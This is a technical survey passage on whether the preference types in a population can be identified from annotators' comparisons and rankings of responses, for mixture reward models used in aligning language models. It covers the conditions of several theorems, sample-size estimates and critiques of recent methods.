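| 3 | 6 | 15 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 35 |

With four items and two types, there is one equation too few, and infinitely many other populations would produce the same votes as a typical one. For K ≥ 2 types, the smallest number of items that gives at least as many equations as unknowns is n = 2K + 1, which leaves exactly one equation to spare. Fang and colleagues use the same kind of count to explain why a single Bradley–Terry model is so restrictive: only n − 1 parameters must fit n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. In a mixture, this restrictiveness makes it possible to find the types.

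A unique solution requires enough equations, but having enough doesn't guarantee one. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown and two solutions, and some equations in a larger system may follow from the others and add no information. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to prove that the solution is unique, which they did using algebra and computation.

They write each reward as the logarithm of a positive score, so that the probability of one item beating another is a ratio such as a₁/(a₁ + a₂). Multiplying out the denominators turns the problem into a system of polynomial equations. They then use a result from algebraic geometry to count the solutions for one choice of parameters and conclude that almost all other choices have the same number.

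This only works if the test case isn't itself an exception. Zhang and colleagues give the example (1 − tx)x = 0, which has only the solution x = 0 when t = 0 but has two solutions for every other t. To rule out such an exception, they compute a Gröbner basis, which rewrites a system of polynomial equations roughly as elimination rewrites a linear one, and check that none of its coefficients is zero at the test case.

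In their test case, one type makes up 30% of the population and gives the five items scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the other gives them scores of 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. The algebra software Magma finds exactly two solutions, the original parameters and the same parameters with the labels swapped. It follows that almost every population of two types over five items is identifiable. To add a sixth item, one can treat the shares and the first five items' scores as known and rearrange the new item's equations into linear ones, which almost always have a single solution. The same step works for each further item.

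The theorem treats the shares as unknown and allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. Populations with shares of exactly 50% form such a set, so a developer who assumes that the two types are equally common can't rely on the theorem directly. Zhang and colleagues check the 70/30 case separately and note that the same procedure can be used for other shares.

Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work in principle for three or more types but leave the problem to future research. The count in the table means that three types need at least seven items, but it seems to be unknown whether seven are enough. Fang and colleagues say in their September 2026 survey that the result for two types fills a long-standing gap and that many more gaps remain open.

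The theorem is also hard to apply to the data developers usually have. It requires annotators to compare all ten pairs among five responses to the same prompt, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares two responses per prompt. If every response has its own free reward and there are two types, such a prompt gives one equation but two unknown reward gaps, one for each type. The types can then be found only if the reward model links different prompts through shared features. The derivation above describes what can be learned this way for linear rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues call extending identification theory to more general reward models an open question.

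### Exceptions that extra items don't remove

Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that, with two or more types and any number of items, some parameter values of the mixture cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons. In their counterexample, each type is indifferent between all the items except one, whose reward differs from type to type.

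Any two ordinary items then split the vote evenly, and the special item has the same chance of beating each of them. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, but the only informative number is the special item's win rate. If that rate is 70%, half of the people could be choosing the special item 80% of the time and the other half 60%, or half could be choosing it 90% of the time and the rest 50%, because they are indifferent. Both populations produce the same votes, even though neither contains opposing camps. The votes can't distinguish them because the items differ in only one way and always by the same amount, so there are no milder comparisons that could separate strong preferences from weak ones.

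Something similar could happen with language models if one response refuses a request and all the others comply in much the same way. Adding another response that complies would give the developer several more pairs to ask about, but almost no new information about the types.

Zhang and colleagues describe an exception, suggested by earlier papers, that also involves opposite camps. In one population, half of the people like items 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In another, half like item 1 and dislike item 2, and the other half feel the reverse. Everyone ranks the remaining items equally, between the ones they like and the ones they dislike. In both populations, each item in every pair is preferred 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think such cases are special enough that assuming them away might be justified.

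### Finite types and continuous preferences

Whether it is reasonable to rule out the exceptions by assumption depends on the population. If there really are two types, they would be exact opposites only by coincidence. Two types over five items have nine free parameters. If one type's rewards must be exactly the negative of the other's, only five remain free, four rewards and one share. A random draw of all nine would almost never satisfy this constraint. The same goes for linear rewards with any finite number of types, since a random draw would almost never give two types exactly opposite weights.

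When preferences vary continuously, unidentifiability is ordinary and no longer requires a coincidence. Suppose the weight people give to brevity follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of people then have a negative weight and prefer long answers. The curve is positive everywhere, so each of them can be matched with somebody who has exactly the opposite weight. By the formula above, this hides about 32% of the population. The share of people who prefer long answers could be anything from zero to 16%, and the votes would be the same. Shifting the mean or widening the curve would change these figures but not remove the ambiguity.

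Chidambaram and colleagues use discrete types only as an approximation to continuous preferences, which affects how one should read a fitted mixture. If a developer fits two types to anonymous votes from the bell curve, the best fit may well be unique, with a definite reward and share for each type. But that uniqueness would come from assuming two types. A different assumption, such as a small group with strong preferences and a large indifferent one, could fit the votes about as well and lead to a different conclusion about how many people want long answers.

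### How much data the near misses need

Even a population that really consists of two types may be close to an exception. Suppose two camps, of 60% and 40%, have exactly opposite rewards for five items, except that each of the smaller camp's rewards is off by a random amount of up to 0.05. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues almost certainly applies, so unlimited data would determine both types.

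The smaller camp's gap between any two items is now within 0.1 of the exact opposite of the larger camp's gap. Because the slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, this difference changes the smaller camp's choice probabilities by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the overall vote by at most 1 point. If the camps were exact opposites, the votes would be the same as in a population where 20% share the larger camp's preferences and 80% are indifferent. The real votes therefore differ from that population's by at most 1 point on any pair.

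Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point near 50% takes about 20,000 comparisons (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). If the rewards are ten times closer to being opposites, it takes a hundred times as many, about two million. Detecting the difference would rule out only one rival explanation. Another population of two types might match the votes even more closely, and estimating the rewards accurately takes more data than rejecting a single alternative.

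Zhang and colleagues set aside such questions by assuming all the probabilities are known exactly. They leave open whether the number of comparisons and the computing time needed to find the parameters grow at a manageable rate.

### Simulations with opposing groups

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to their pooled comparisons. The opposing preferences largely cancel, so the fitted weights are close to zero. The model's mean squared error is 0.008 against the pooled preferences, but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted probability, the model is typically off by about 9 percentage points for the whole population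 and about 25 points for either group.

A second simulation varies how much the groups differ. As the diversity parameter rises from 0 to 3, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error increases from 1.08 to 4.32. A developer who checks a reward model only against pooled votes could easily miss this increase. The paper recommends that researchers disclose which groups their annotators come from, report results within each group, quantify the identification gap, and test how sensitive the results are to the mixture they assume.

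These simulations don't by themselves show that the groups are unidentifiable. A single reward can't represent two opposing groups, so it would make large errors within them even if every comparison were labelled with the right group. The paper's theoretical claim is that whenever groups hold conflicting preferences, no number of pooled comparisons can identify both the make-up of the population and each group's preferences. This is true if the groups are exact opposites. But if two groups conflict less symmetrically, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that, with at least five items, pooled comparisons almost always identify both the make-up and the preferences.

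A better test is to fit a mixture. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with phrases scored on five personality traits. For example, "act wild and crazy" counts towards extraversion. They simulate users with three personalities. Two of the personalities are exact opposites, and each belongs to 30% of users. The other 40% of users care about different traits. Each user makes one comparison. The table gives the share of choices that each of three methods predicted correctly.

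| Method | One opposite | The other opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (ordinary DPO) | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture fitted with EM | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

For the two opposite personalities, the mixture did little better than chance, and overall it did about as well as a single model. This would be expected if the opposites' votes cancel and only the third personality affects the data. The models that knew the true types also had a large amount of training data, so the gap between them and the mixture isn't due to anonymity alone. The experiment also doesn't rule out that EM stopped at a poor solution. But even a perfect algorithm could not have recovered the two opposite personalities, because the votes contained no information about them.

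## Do choices among three or more responses solve the problem?

When opposite preferences cancel in every pairwise vote, asking more people doesn't help. Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each person three responses and asking for the favourite, which might. They rely on a theorem from econometrics. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that, under certain conditions, choices among several options reveal how tastes are distributed in a population, whatever the shape of that distribution. One anonymous choice per person is enough.

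### How a third option breaks the tie

Pairwise votes couldn't distinguish a population in which 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones from one in which 20% like short answers and 80% are indifferent. Suppose everyone now chooses among a short, a medium and a long answer. In pairwise votes, people who like short answers pick short over medium, and medium over long, 75% of the time. Under the Plackett–Luce model, when offered all three, they pick the short answer 9 times in 13, the medium one 3 times and the long one once. People who like long answers do the reverse, and indifferent people pick each answer a third of the time.

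| Population | Short is favourite | Medium is favourite | Long is favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% like short answers, 40% like long ones | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| 20% like short answers, 80% are indifferent | 41% | 31% | 28% |

In direct comparisons, both populations still choose the short answer over the long one 58% of the time. But the medium answer gets fewer first choices in the 60/40 population, where nearly everyone likes another answer better. About 240 choices give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

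With three responses, opposite preferences no longer cancel, because an indifferent person picks each response a third of the time instead of half. Someone who loves a response can pick it up to 67 percentage points more often than that, while someone who hates it can pick it at most 33 points less often.

To see how far this goes, offer response A together with two other responses that have identical features. Write z for the lead in reward that a person gives A over either of the others, and suppose that a developer can scale the difference in features by a factor t. Averaged over the population, the probability that A is the favourite is

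1/3 + (2/9) t E[z] + (1/27) t² E[z²] − (1/81) t³ E[z³] + …

where E is the average over people. For a pairwise vote, the corresponding series is

1/2 + (1/4) t E[z] − (1/48) t³ E[z³] + …

The pairwise series has no even powers, so E[z²], which measures how strongly people feel in either direction, doesn't affect the vote. With three options, every power appears, so we can recover the moments E[z], E[z²], E[z³] and so on from how the vote changes with t. Doing this for differences in every direction of the feature space gives all the moments of the weights β, which determine the whole distribution under a mild condition.

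### What the theorem requires of the data

In the version that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data, the first condition is that the moments exist and don't grow too fast. Specifically, the Carleman condition requires the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l to be infinite, where mₗ is the average of the lth power of β's length. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it, as does any finite set of types, because its weights are bounded. A lognormal distribution, which economists sometimes use for a weight that must be positive, does not. Nobody can check this condition from a finite dataset, but it is probably the least worrying of the conditions because it rules out only populations where extremely strong preferences are fairly common.

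The second condition is that the features of each response vary over an open set around zero, so the data must contain small changes in every direction, including every combination of features. Chidambaram and colleagues take this to mean enough variation along dimensions such as helpfulness, harmfulness and coherence. This is a demanding condition for text. If every longer answer in a dataset is also more detailed in proportion, the choices reveal only a combined weight on length and detail. People who like length as much as they dislike detail would look indifferent. Some features, such as whether a response refuses a request, don't vary continuously. If the features come from the last layer of a language model, there may be thousands of them, and a dataset covers only a limited number of combinations.

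The variation doesn't have to be large. *Real analytic discrete choice models of demand* shows that the choice probabilities in this model are real analytic for any distribution of tastes, so their exact values in a small region determine them everywhere. However, small variation requires a lot of data. If the gaps in reward between the short, medium and long answers were ten times smaller, distinguishing the two populations in the table by how often people choose the medium answer would take about 1.5 million choices instead of 240. The useful term depends on the square of the gap, so the difference to be detected would be a hundred times smaller.

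The third condition is that people's tastes are independent of the features they see. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by saying developers assign prompts to annotators at random, and they extend the assumption to responses. The assumption is plausible for a paid annotation project but much less so for a chatbot that collects feedback on users' own conversations. Suppose people who like long answers mostly ask about history, while people who like short ones mostly ask about the weather. Their choices would look much like those of a single population that wants long answers about history and short ones about the weather.

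The theorem also requires at least three options, so it doesn't apply to pairwise datasets such as *HelpSteer3-Preference*. And it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas reward models normally learn their features during training.

Even if all this holds, the result depends on people choosing among three options exactly as the model predicts. This assumption has a well-known problem, which economists usually illustrate with red and blue buses. Suppose two of the three responses are near-copies and everybody likes all three equally. The model predicts that the distinct response gets a third of the choices, but people may treat the copies as one option and pick the distinct response half the time. If the distinct response also ties with each copy in pairwise votes, the model can match these choices only by splitting people into two groups, one that nearly always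 picks it and one that nearly never does. The fitted model would then show strong disagreement where there is none. Language models often produce near-copies when given the same prompt repeatedly, so developers would have to choose carefully which responses to show together.

Chidambaram and colleagues test three-way choices on their simulated personalities, two of which are exact opposites. Each user again makes a single choice.

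| Data | One opposite | The other opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Accuracy for the opposites rises by about 5 percentage points on average but stays about 18 points below that of models trained with the true types. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since picking a favourite among three responses gives two comparisons instead of one. The features also don't meet the theorem's second condition, because each phrase scores −1, 0 or 1 on one trait. The experiment therefore gives modest support for three-way choices, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can recover the types in practice.

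### Ranking a fixed set of responses

The theorem of Fox and colleagues needs features that vary from one question to the next. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study a fixed set of m items with no features, where each of k types has its own reward for every item. Each person ranks all the items. Zhao and colleagues prove three results:

- If m is at most 2k − 1, some populations are not identifiable.
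- Two types over four or more items are always identifiable, up to swapping the labels.
- If m is at least 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, the types are generically identifiable. (The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.)

The second result improves on pairwise votes, which leave some exceptions however many items there are.

The first result uses the same kind of population as the earlier counterexample for pairwise votes, where only one item stands out. A ranking then provides information only through that item's position. The probabilities of its m possible positions add up to one, so the data supply m − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are the item's reward for each of the k types and k − 1 independent type shares, for a total of 2k − 1. If m is at most 2k − 1, the data supply too few numbers to determine the unknowns.

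The following example uses the formula in Zhao and colleagues' proof. Take three responses, one that refuses a request and two equally good ones that comply. In one population, 70% of people rank the refusal first with probability 0.4, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.8. In a second population, 20% rank it first with probability 0.2, and the other 80% do so with probability 0.6. In both populations, the refusal comes first 52% of the time, second 29% and third 19%, and every full ranking is as likely in one population as in the other. Yet everyone in the first population likes the refusal best, while a fifth of the second population likes it least.

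The number of types that rankings can handle grows quickly with the number of items if one is willing to allow exceptions:

| Items ranked | Exceptions certainly exist from | Almost all populations identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 types | 2 types |
| 8 | 5 types | 6 types |
| 10 | 6 types | 24 types |

With eight items and six types, for instance, some populations can't be identified, but they have measure zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may not matter much in practice. They are more worried about Gormley and Murphy's (2008) analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four types to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Five is below both the eight-item threshold for four types and the six-item minimum for the generic result. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, though nobody has shown that one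 does.

Three options are enough for any number of types in one theorem, while the other requires 2k items to avoid exceptions, because the theorems differ in how much the questions can vary. In the refusal example, each ranking of one fixed set is equally likely in both populations. If the reward is linear in the features, a developer can also ask about a milder refusal, whose lead or deficit is half as large for everyone. The milder refusal would come first 43.2% of the time in the first population and 42.4% in the second. Every new version of the refusal adds equations without adding unknowns, so three options at a time can eventually determine any number of types. This doesn't work if each item has its own unrelated reward, because new items then add new unknowns.

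The two theorems also use different standards. The 2k bound concerns identifiability without exceptions, so a typical population may still be identifiable below it. With four items, the probabilities of the 24 possible rankings give 23 independent numbers, while three types have only 11 unknowns. There are more equations than unknowns, but that doesn't prove the solution is unique.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) apply the generic result to robots in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. In one task, a robot must put a banana on a shelf. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom one is for toys. People disagree about the best choice, and the algorithm has no record of who gave which ranking. Myers and colleagues assume linear rewards and ask for rankings of K robot movements at a time, chosen from a larger collection.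 Their corollary extends the factorial bound from a single set of K items to this setting, so rankings of six movements are enough for two types and rankings of eight are enough for six. Their algorithm needs the extension because it selects which movements to ask about next, which it couldn't do if there were only K in total.

A result that holds for almost all populations may not hold when rewards are linear in features. "Almost all populations" refers to populations whose rewards for each item can take any value. If there are fewer features than items, linear rewards occupy a lower-dimensional part of that space, which can lie entirely within the exceptions. For example, if the only feature is whether the robot knocks something over and only one of eight movements does so, every population has the structure of the refusal example. With five or six types, some of these populations produce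 identical rankings. This can't happen with two types, because the result for two types has no exceptions.

### When triples hide a connection

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw on this theory in *MoPLEx*, a method that fits a mixture of language models to rankings of responses. They give an example with four responses, where half of the people rank them ABCD and the other half BADC. In a second population, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. If each person ranks only three of the four responses, the two populations give the same results:

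| Responses shown | ABCD and BADC | ABDC and BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD, BAD | ABD, BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD, ADC | ADC, ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD, BDC | BDC, BCD |

Suppose two populations both split evenly on A against B and on C against D, but differ in which opinions go together. In the first, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. Telling the populations apart requires the same person's opinion on both pairs, which involves all four responses.

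The two populations in the example produce identical pairwise votes only if each person always chooses consistently. Under the Plackett–Luce model people are sometimes inconsistent, and this inconsistency provides extra information. Suppose that each person assigns rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the responses, from most to least preferred. A then beats C 88% of the time in the first population and 84% in the second, so the populations can be told apart even from pairwise votes. But if A and B each have 5 more units of reward, the figures become 99.91% and 99.86%, a difference that is very hard to detect. Under this model, the pairwise votes can therefore be nearly identical, but they match exactly only in the limit as the lead of A and B over C and D grows.

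### Responses that nobody ranked

Most datasets have short rankings, so Li and colleagues lengthen them artificially. A base model generates extra responses to each prompt, and the algorithm places them below the ones that people ranked, in no particular order. If an annotator preferred A to B, the probability of the lengthened ranking for a given type is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + Z) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + Z),

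where Z is the sum of e^r over the generated responses. Li and colleagues claim that this makes k types identifiable if there are at least k generated responses and each type gives them all different scores.

No annotator saw the generated responses, so their position at the bottom is an assumption. Li and colleagues support it with ranking models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with rankings by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. These models scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones and put none in the top two. Up to 19% are therefore in the wrong place, and the check relies on trained models instead of annotators. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some generated responses may deserve a higher rank.

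A more basic problem is that lengthening the rankings adds no information about the annotators. The base model writes the extra responses, and the algorithm always puts them last, whoever did the ranking. If two populations produce each original ranking equally often, each lengthened ranking will also be equally common in both, so no algorithm can use the lengthened rankings to tell the populations apart.

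The formula leads to the same conclusion. Making Z smaller always raises the likelihood, so if the reward model can score each response freely, the best fit lowers the generated responses' scores without limit. Z then approaches zero, and the expression becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, which brings back the original ambiguity. In a neural network, lowering the scores of some texts also affects the scores of others, so the extra responses could still improve the fit, as they did in Li and colleagues' tests on real data. But any improvement would come from assuming that every type dislikes the same texts.

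The proof of identifiability doesn't apply to these data either. It uses the probability that a generated response comes first, which the developer could estimate only if annotators ranked generated responses alongside the others. The proof also contains an error. Li and colleagues arrange the probabilities in a square matrix and try to show that no row is a combination of the others, but in the first of their two cases they start by assuming that some rows are combinations of two others.

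The claim is false for some populations. Suppose there are five types, and each ranks its top two of five generated responses. Rescale each type's values of e^r to add up to one, and treat them as the coordinates of a point. If the points for all the types lie on a straight line, the probability of each possible top two is a weighted sum of the same nine functions of position on that line. Nine functions are too few to separate ten positions, so we can divide ten positions into two populations of five types with identical top-two probabilities.

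If annotators ranked the generated responses themselves, the longer rankings would contain real information, and the theorems of Zhao and colleagues would apply. This would cost more, but it is the only version of the remedy that changes what we can learn from the data.

### Knowing the types without knowing who belongs to them

Li and colleagues also run a synthetic test. Each response is a list of k integers, and type 1 ranks responses by the first integer, type 2 by the second, and so on. They train Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, with expectation–maximisation and check how often it assigns a new ranking to the right type. With pairs, accuracy for three or four types is close to random guessing, even after 100,000 training examples. Accuracy rises as the rankings get longer. They see this as confirmation that short rankings don't identify the types.

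But the test measures whether the model can classify a person from one ranking, which can be impossible even when the types are known perfectly. Suppose that the integers are independent, no two are equal, and the types are equally common. If all types agree on a pair, a person's choice says nothing about their type. If they disagree, the choice only rules out the types on the other side. The best possible accuracy is then:

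| Responses ranked | Two types | Three types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 47% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% | 78% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Accuracy would therefore rise with longer rankings even if there were never any doubt about the types.

This limit doesn't explain the whole result. Random guessing gives 33% for three types and 25% for four, well below the ceilings of 58% and 47%, so the training also failed to find the right types. In principle, pairwise votes can identify the types if each type's reward is a weighted sum of the integers. Nobody is then indifferent and no two types are opposites, so unlimited votes would show that each type follows a different integer. But a neural network can represent many other rewards, some of which might fit the votes equally well. Expectation–maximisation may also have stopped at a poor solution. The 2k bound doesn't show which explanation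 is right, because it concerns one fixed set of items and would also apply to pairwise votes from two types, where the model did better than chance.

In the 60/40 population, choices among the short, medium and long answers can reveal both types and their shares. But someone who knew the types and shares exactly and saw only one choice from each person would still put 17% of people in the wrong group.

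## What do several answers from the same annotator add?

Suppose half of all annotators choose A over B with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Anonymous votes split 50/50, just as they would if everyone flipped a coin, so even a million single votes could not distinguish this population from one of coin-flippers. If each person answers twice, someone from either half gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a coin-flipper. About 20 people who answer twice are usually enough to tell which population they come from.

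The second question can differ from the first, as the earlier example of short and long answers on two prompts showed. Linked answers also settle the earlier case where half of the people rank four responses ABCD and half BADC, because two comparisons per person show whether those who prefer A to B tend to prefer C to D.

More answers from each person also make it easier to tell which camp they belong to. If a developer knows the two camps and assigns each person to one by the majority of their answers, 10% of people end up in the wrong camp with one answer each, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five.

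### Why two answers aren't enough

With two answers per person, we can tell that the camps exist, but some other populations would give the same results. The table assumes that each person's probability of choosing A is the same on every question.

| Population | One answer is A | Two answers agree | Three answers are all A | Four answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
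| Two equal camps, choosing A 90% and 10% of the time | 50% | 82% | 36.5% | 65.6% |
| 40% choose A 99% of the time, 60% choose it 17% of the time | 50% | 82% | 39.1% | 66.5% |
| 32% always choose A, 32% never do, 36% flip a coin | 50% | 82% | 36.5% | 68.5% |

A third answer separates the two populations that consist of two types. To see how it does this, take everyone who chose A on the third question and tabulate their first two answers, as shares of the whole population. For the equal camps, 36.5% answered A both times, and each of the other three combinations has 4.5%. Among those who chose B on the third question, 36.5% answered B both times, and the other combinations again have 4.5% each. Both tables mix the same two camps, but in different proportions. As matrices, they are

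T(A) = L D(A) R and T(B) = L D(B) R.

The columns of L are the camps' probabilities of choosing A and B on the first question, and the rows of R are the same for the second. D(A) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each camp's share multiplied by its probability of choosing A on the third question, and D(B) is the same for B. Multiplying T(A) by the inverse of T(B) cancels R and leaves L D(A) D(B)⁻¹ L⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning, are the columns of L. In the example, the matrix has rows (9.11, −1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvectors are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are the two camps' probabilities on the first question.

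With only two answers there is a single table, L D R, and different camps can produce the same table, because inserting a matrix and its inverse between the factors leaves the product unchanged. The method also fails if the camps answer any of the three questions alike, because then either one of the inverses doesn't exist or the third answer doesn't change the proportions.

### How many answers identify how many types

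Joseph Kruskal proved a general version of this in the 1970s. It covers r types and three questions, each with any number of possible answers, and assumes that a person's answers are independent given their type. For each question, write the types' answer probabilities as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every type has a positive share and the three ranks satisfy

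I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the joint probabilities of the three answers determine the types and their shares, up to relabelling. For two types the sum has to be 6, so the types must differ on all three questions.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extend this to longer questionnaires by sorting the questions into three groups. They treat the whole pattern of answers within a group as one answer. Two yes/no questions have four possible patterns, so five questions split into groups of two, two and one can give ranks of 4, 4 and 2, just enough for four types. In general, r types are generically identifiable if each person answers at least

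2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

yes/no questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. That makes three answers for two types, five for four types, seven for eight and nine for sixteen.

Four yes/no questions per annotator are too few to identify three types, even though there are 14 unknowns and the answers supply 15 independent numbers. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman which shows that the possible populations produce only a 13-dimensional set of answer distributions, so infinitely many populations fit a typical distribution in that set. With a fifth question, three types become generically identifiable.

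For a reward model, this is a large improvement over anonymous votes. Each question can be a different prompt with just two responses, and the types' answer probabilities on one prompt can be unrelated to those on another. The theorem covers two types with exactly opposite preferences, because their answer probabilities are linearly independent unless both types answer 50/50. It also applies if the developer fixes the types' shares in advance, for instance at 50% each. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues for anonymous votes needed a separate check in that case.

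Zhang and colleagues also point out that a ranking of n responses contains n − 1 comparisons known to come from the same person. Rankings therefore provide more information than pairwise votes partly because they show which comparisons came from the same annotator. A developer can also get this information by recording who answered each pairwise comparison.

The result assumes that the developer knows the number of types. In the table, three answers can't distinguish the two equal camps from the population with three types. The fourth answer separates them, but another population with more types may then match all four. If preferences vary continuously, no fixed number of yes/no answers determines their distribution.

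### Annotators who answer different questions

The formula also assumes that the same people answer the same questions, but annotators usually see only a small, varying part of a dataset. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, study this case for mixtures of Plackett–Luce models with n responses and r types. The developer selects some pairs of responses in advance, and each person compares the responses in a few of these pairs, picked at random.

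Their method records each answer as +1 or −1 and each unanswered pair as 0. Averaged over people, the product of the answers to pairs j and k is proportional to

∑ₐ qₐ Pⱼₐ Pₖₐ,

where qₐ is the share of type a and Pⱼₐ is its lean on pair j, the probability that it picks one response minus the probability that it picks the other. Products of three answers give a similar sum with three leans. The algorithm breaks these averages down into the shares and leans of the individual types. It then turns each type's leans into scores with a random walk that tends to move from a response to one the type prefers, so that the walk spends more time on better responses.

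Oh and Shah prove that this works under three conditions. The pairs must connect all the responses, because otherwise the scores of separate clusters have no common scale. No type's leans can be a weighted sum of the other types' leans. There must also be enough pairs, and the differences between types must be spread over many of them.

The second condition excludes camps that are exactly opposite, because one camp's leans are then −1 times the other's. Kruskal's theorem shows that linked answers identify even these camps, so the limitation comes from the method, which uses only the products of answers and discards the simple averages. Camps that are almost opposite satisfy the condition, but the number of people the proof requires grows steeply as the camps get closer to exact opposites.

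Even in good cases the requirement is large. If the types are about equally common and sufficiently different, the number of people grows as

r^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴.

Doubling the number of responses multiplies the upper bound on the requirement by more than eight, and doubling the number of types multiplies it by about eleven. The bound has an unspecified constant, so the real requirement could be much lower. The number of types must also be well below n^(2/7), where n is the number of responses, which is about 7 for 1,000 responses.

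For two types, the number of people that Oh and Shah's guarantee requires grows as n³, ignoring logarithms, if each person makes only a few comparisons, and as n² if each person answers a fixed fraction of the selected pairs. The number of selected pairs grows roughly in proportion to n, so the total number of answers is about the same in both cases. Under this guarantee, longer sessions reduce the number of people a developer has to recruit but not the amount of labelling.

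### Fitting each annotator alone

At the other extreme, each person answers so many questions that a developer can fit a reward to them individually and doesn't need types. Chidambaram and colleagues state when this is possible for a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. The log-odds of each choice a person makes give a linear equation in their d weights. If the questions vary enough to give d independent equations, only one set of weights solves them. This also works for continuous preferences, and even if someone else wants the exact opposite.

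The equations require the person's exact choice probabilities, and a single answer gives very little information about a probability. An answer is most informative when the person is close to indifferent. Even then, if someone answers m questions and the reward depends on d features, the average squared error in an unbiased estimate of their reward gaps is at least about 4d/m. Getting the typical error down to 0.5 therefore takes at least about 16 answers per feature from each person.

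With five features, such as relevance, style and length, that means 80 questions, which is manageable in one session. With 4,096 features from the last layer of a language model, it means about 65,000 questions, which would take one annotator about 550 hours at 30 seconds each. Chidambaram and colleagues likewise expect the number of answers needed to grow without limit as reward models get richer. Assuming most people have similar weights would reduce that number, but the individual fits would then depend partly on that assumption.

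Individual fits also tend to exaggerate how much people differ. Each person's estimate contains its own random error, so the estimates are more spread out than the real rewards. A developer who treats these estimates as people's true preferences could find disagreement among people who all want the same thing.

### Wavering, lasting disagreement and indifference

Before looking for types, a developer may want to know whether there is any lasting disagreement to explain. Saravanan and colleagues study this one comparison at a time, without assuming that people have rewards or fall into a fixed number of types. On a given comparison, each person has some probability of preferring A, of preferring B, and of answering "neither" if the interface allows it. Call the probability of A minus the probability of B the person's lean, which ranges from −1 to 1. Three quantities then describe the population:

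- μ is the average lean.
- τ is the variance of the lean between people, or persistent disagreement.
- α is the average probability of "neither", or non-binary mass.

If the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that people who would have said "neither" flip a fair coin. A then wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous votes determine μ. They leave τ and α open within a region:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

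Both limits hold because nobody's lean can be larger than their probability of having a preference at all. Averaging this over people gives the first limit. For the second, the square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value, so the average squared lean, which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination inside the region is possible. They take a population where everyone is alike, so τ is zero, and one where everyone is either completely decided or completely undecided, so τ is as large as possible. Mixing the two gives every value of τ in between.

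If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, so α can be anything up to 0.6 and τ can be as high as 0.84. The following populations all produce that split.

| Population | τ | α | Same person agrees with themselves | Says "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 58% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 70% | 60% |
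| Everyone prefers A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 58% | 60% |

In the first of these populations, a developer could treat disagreement as noise and collect more votes. In the second, personalising the system would help. In the last two, it would make sense to find out why so many people have no preference. With only anonymous forced choices, the developer can't tell which of these to do.

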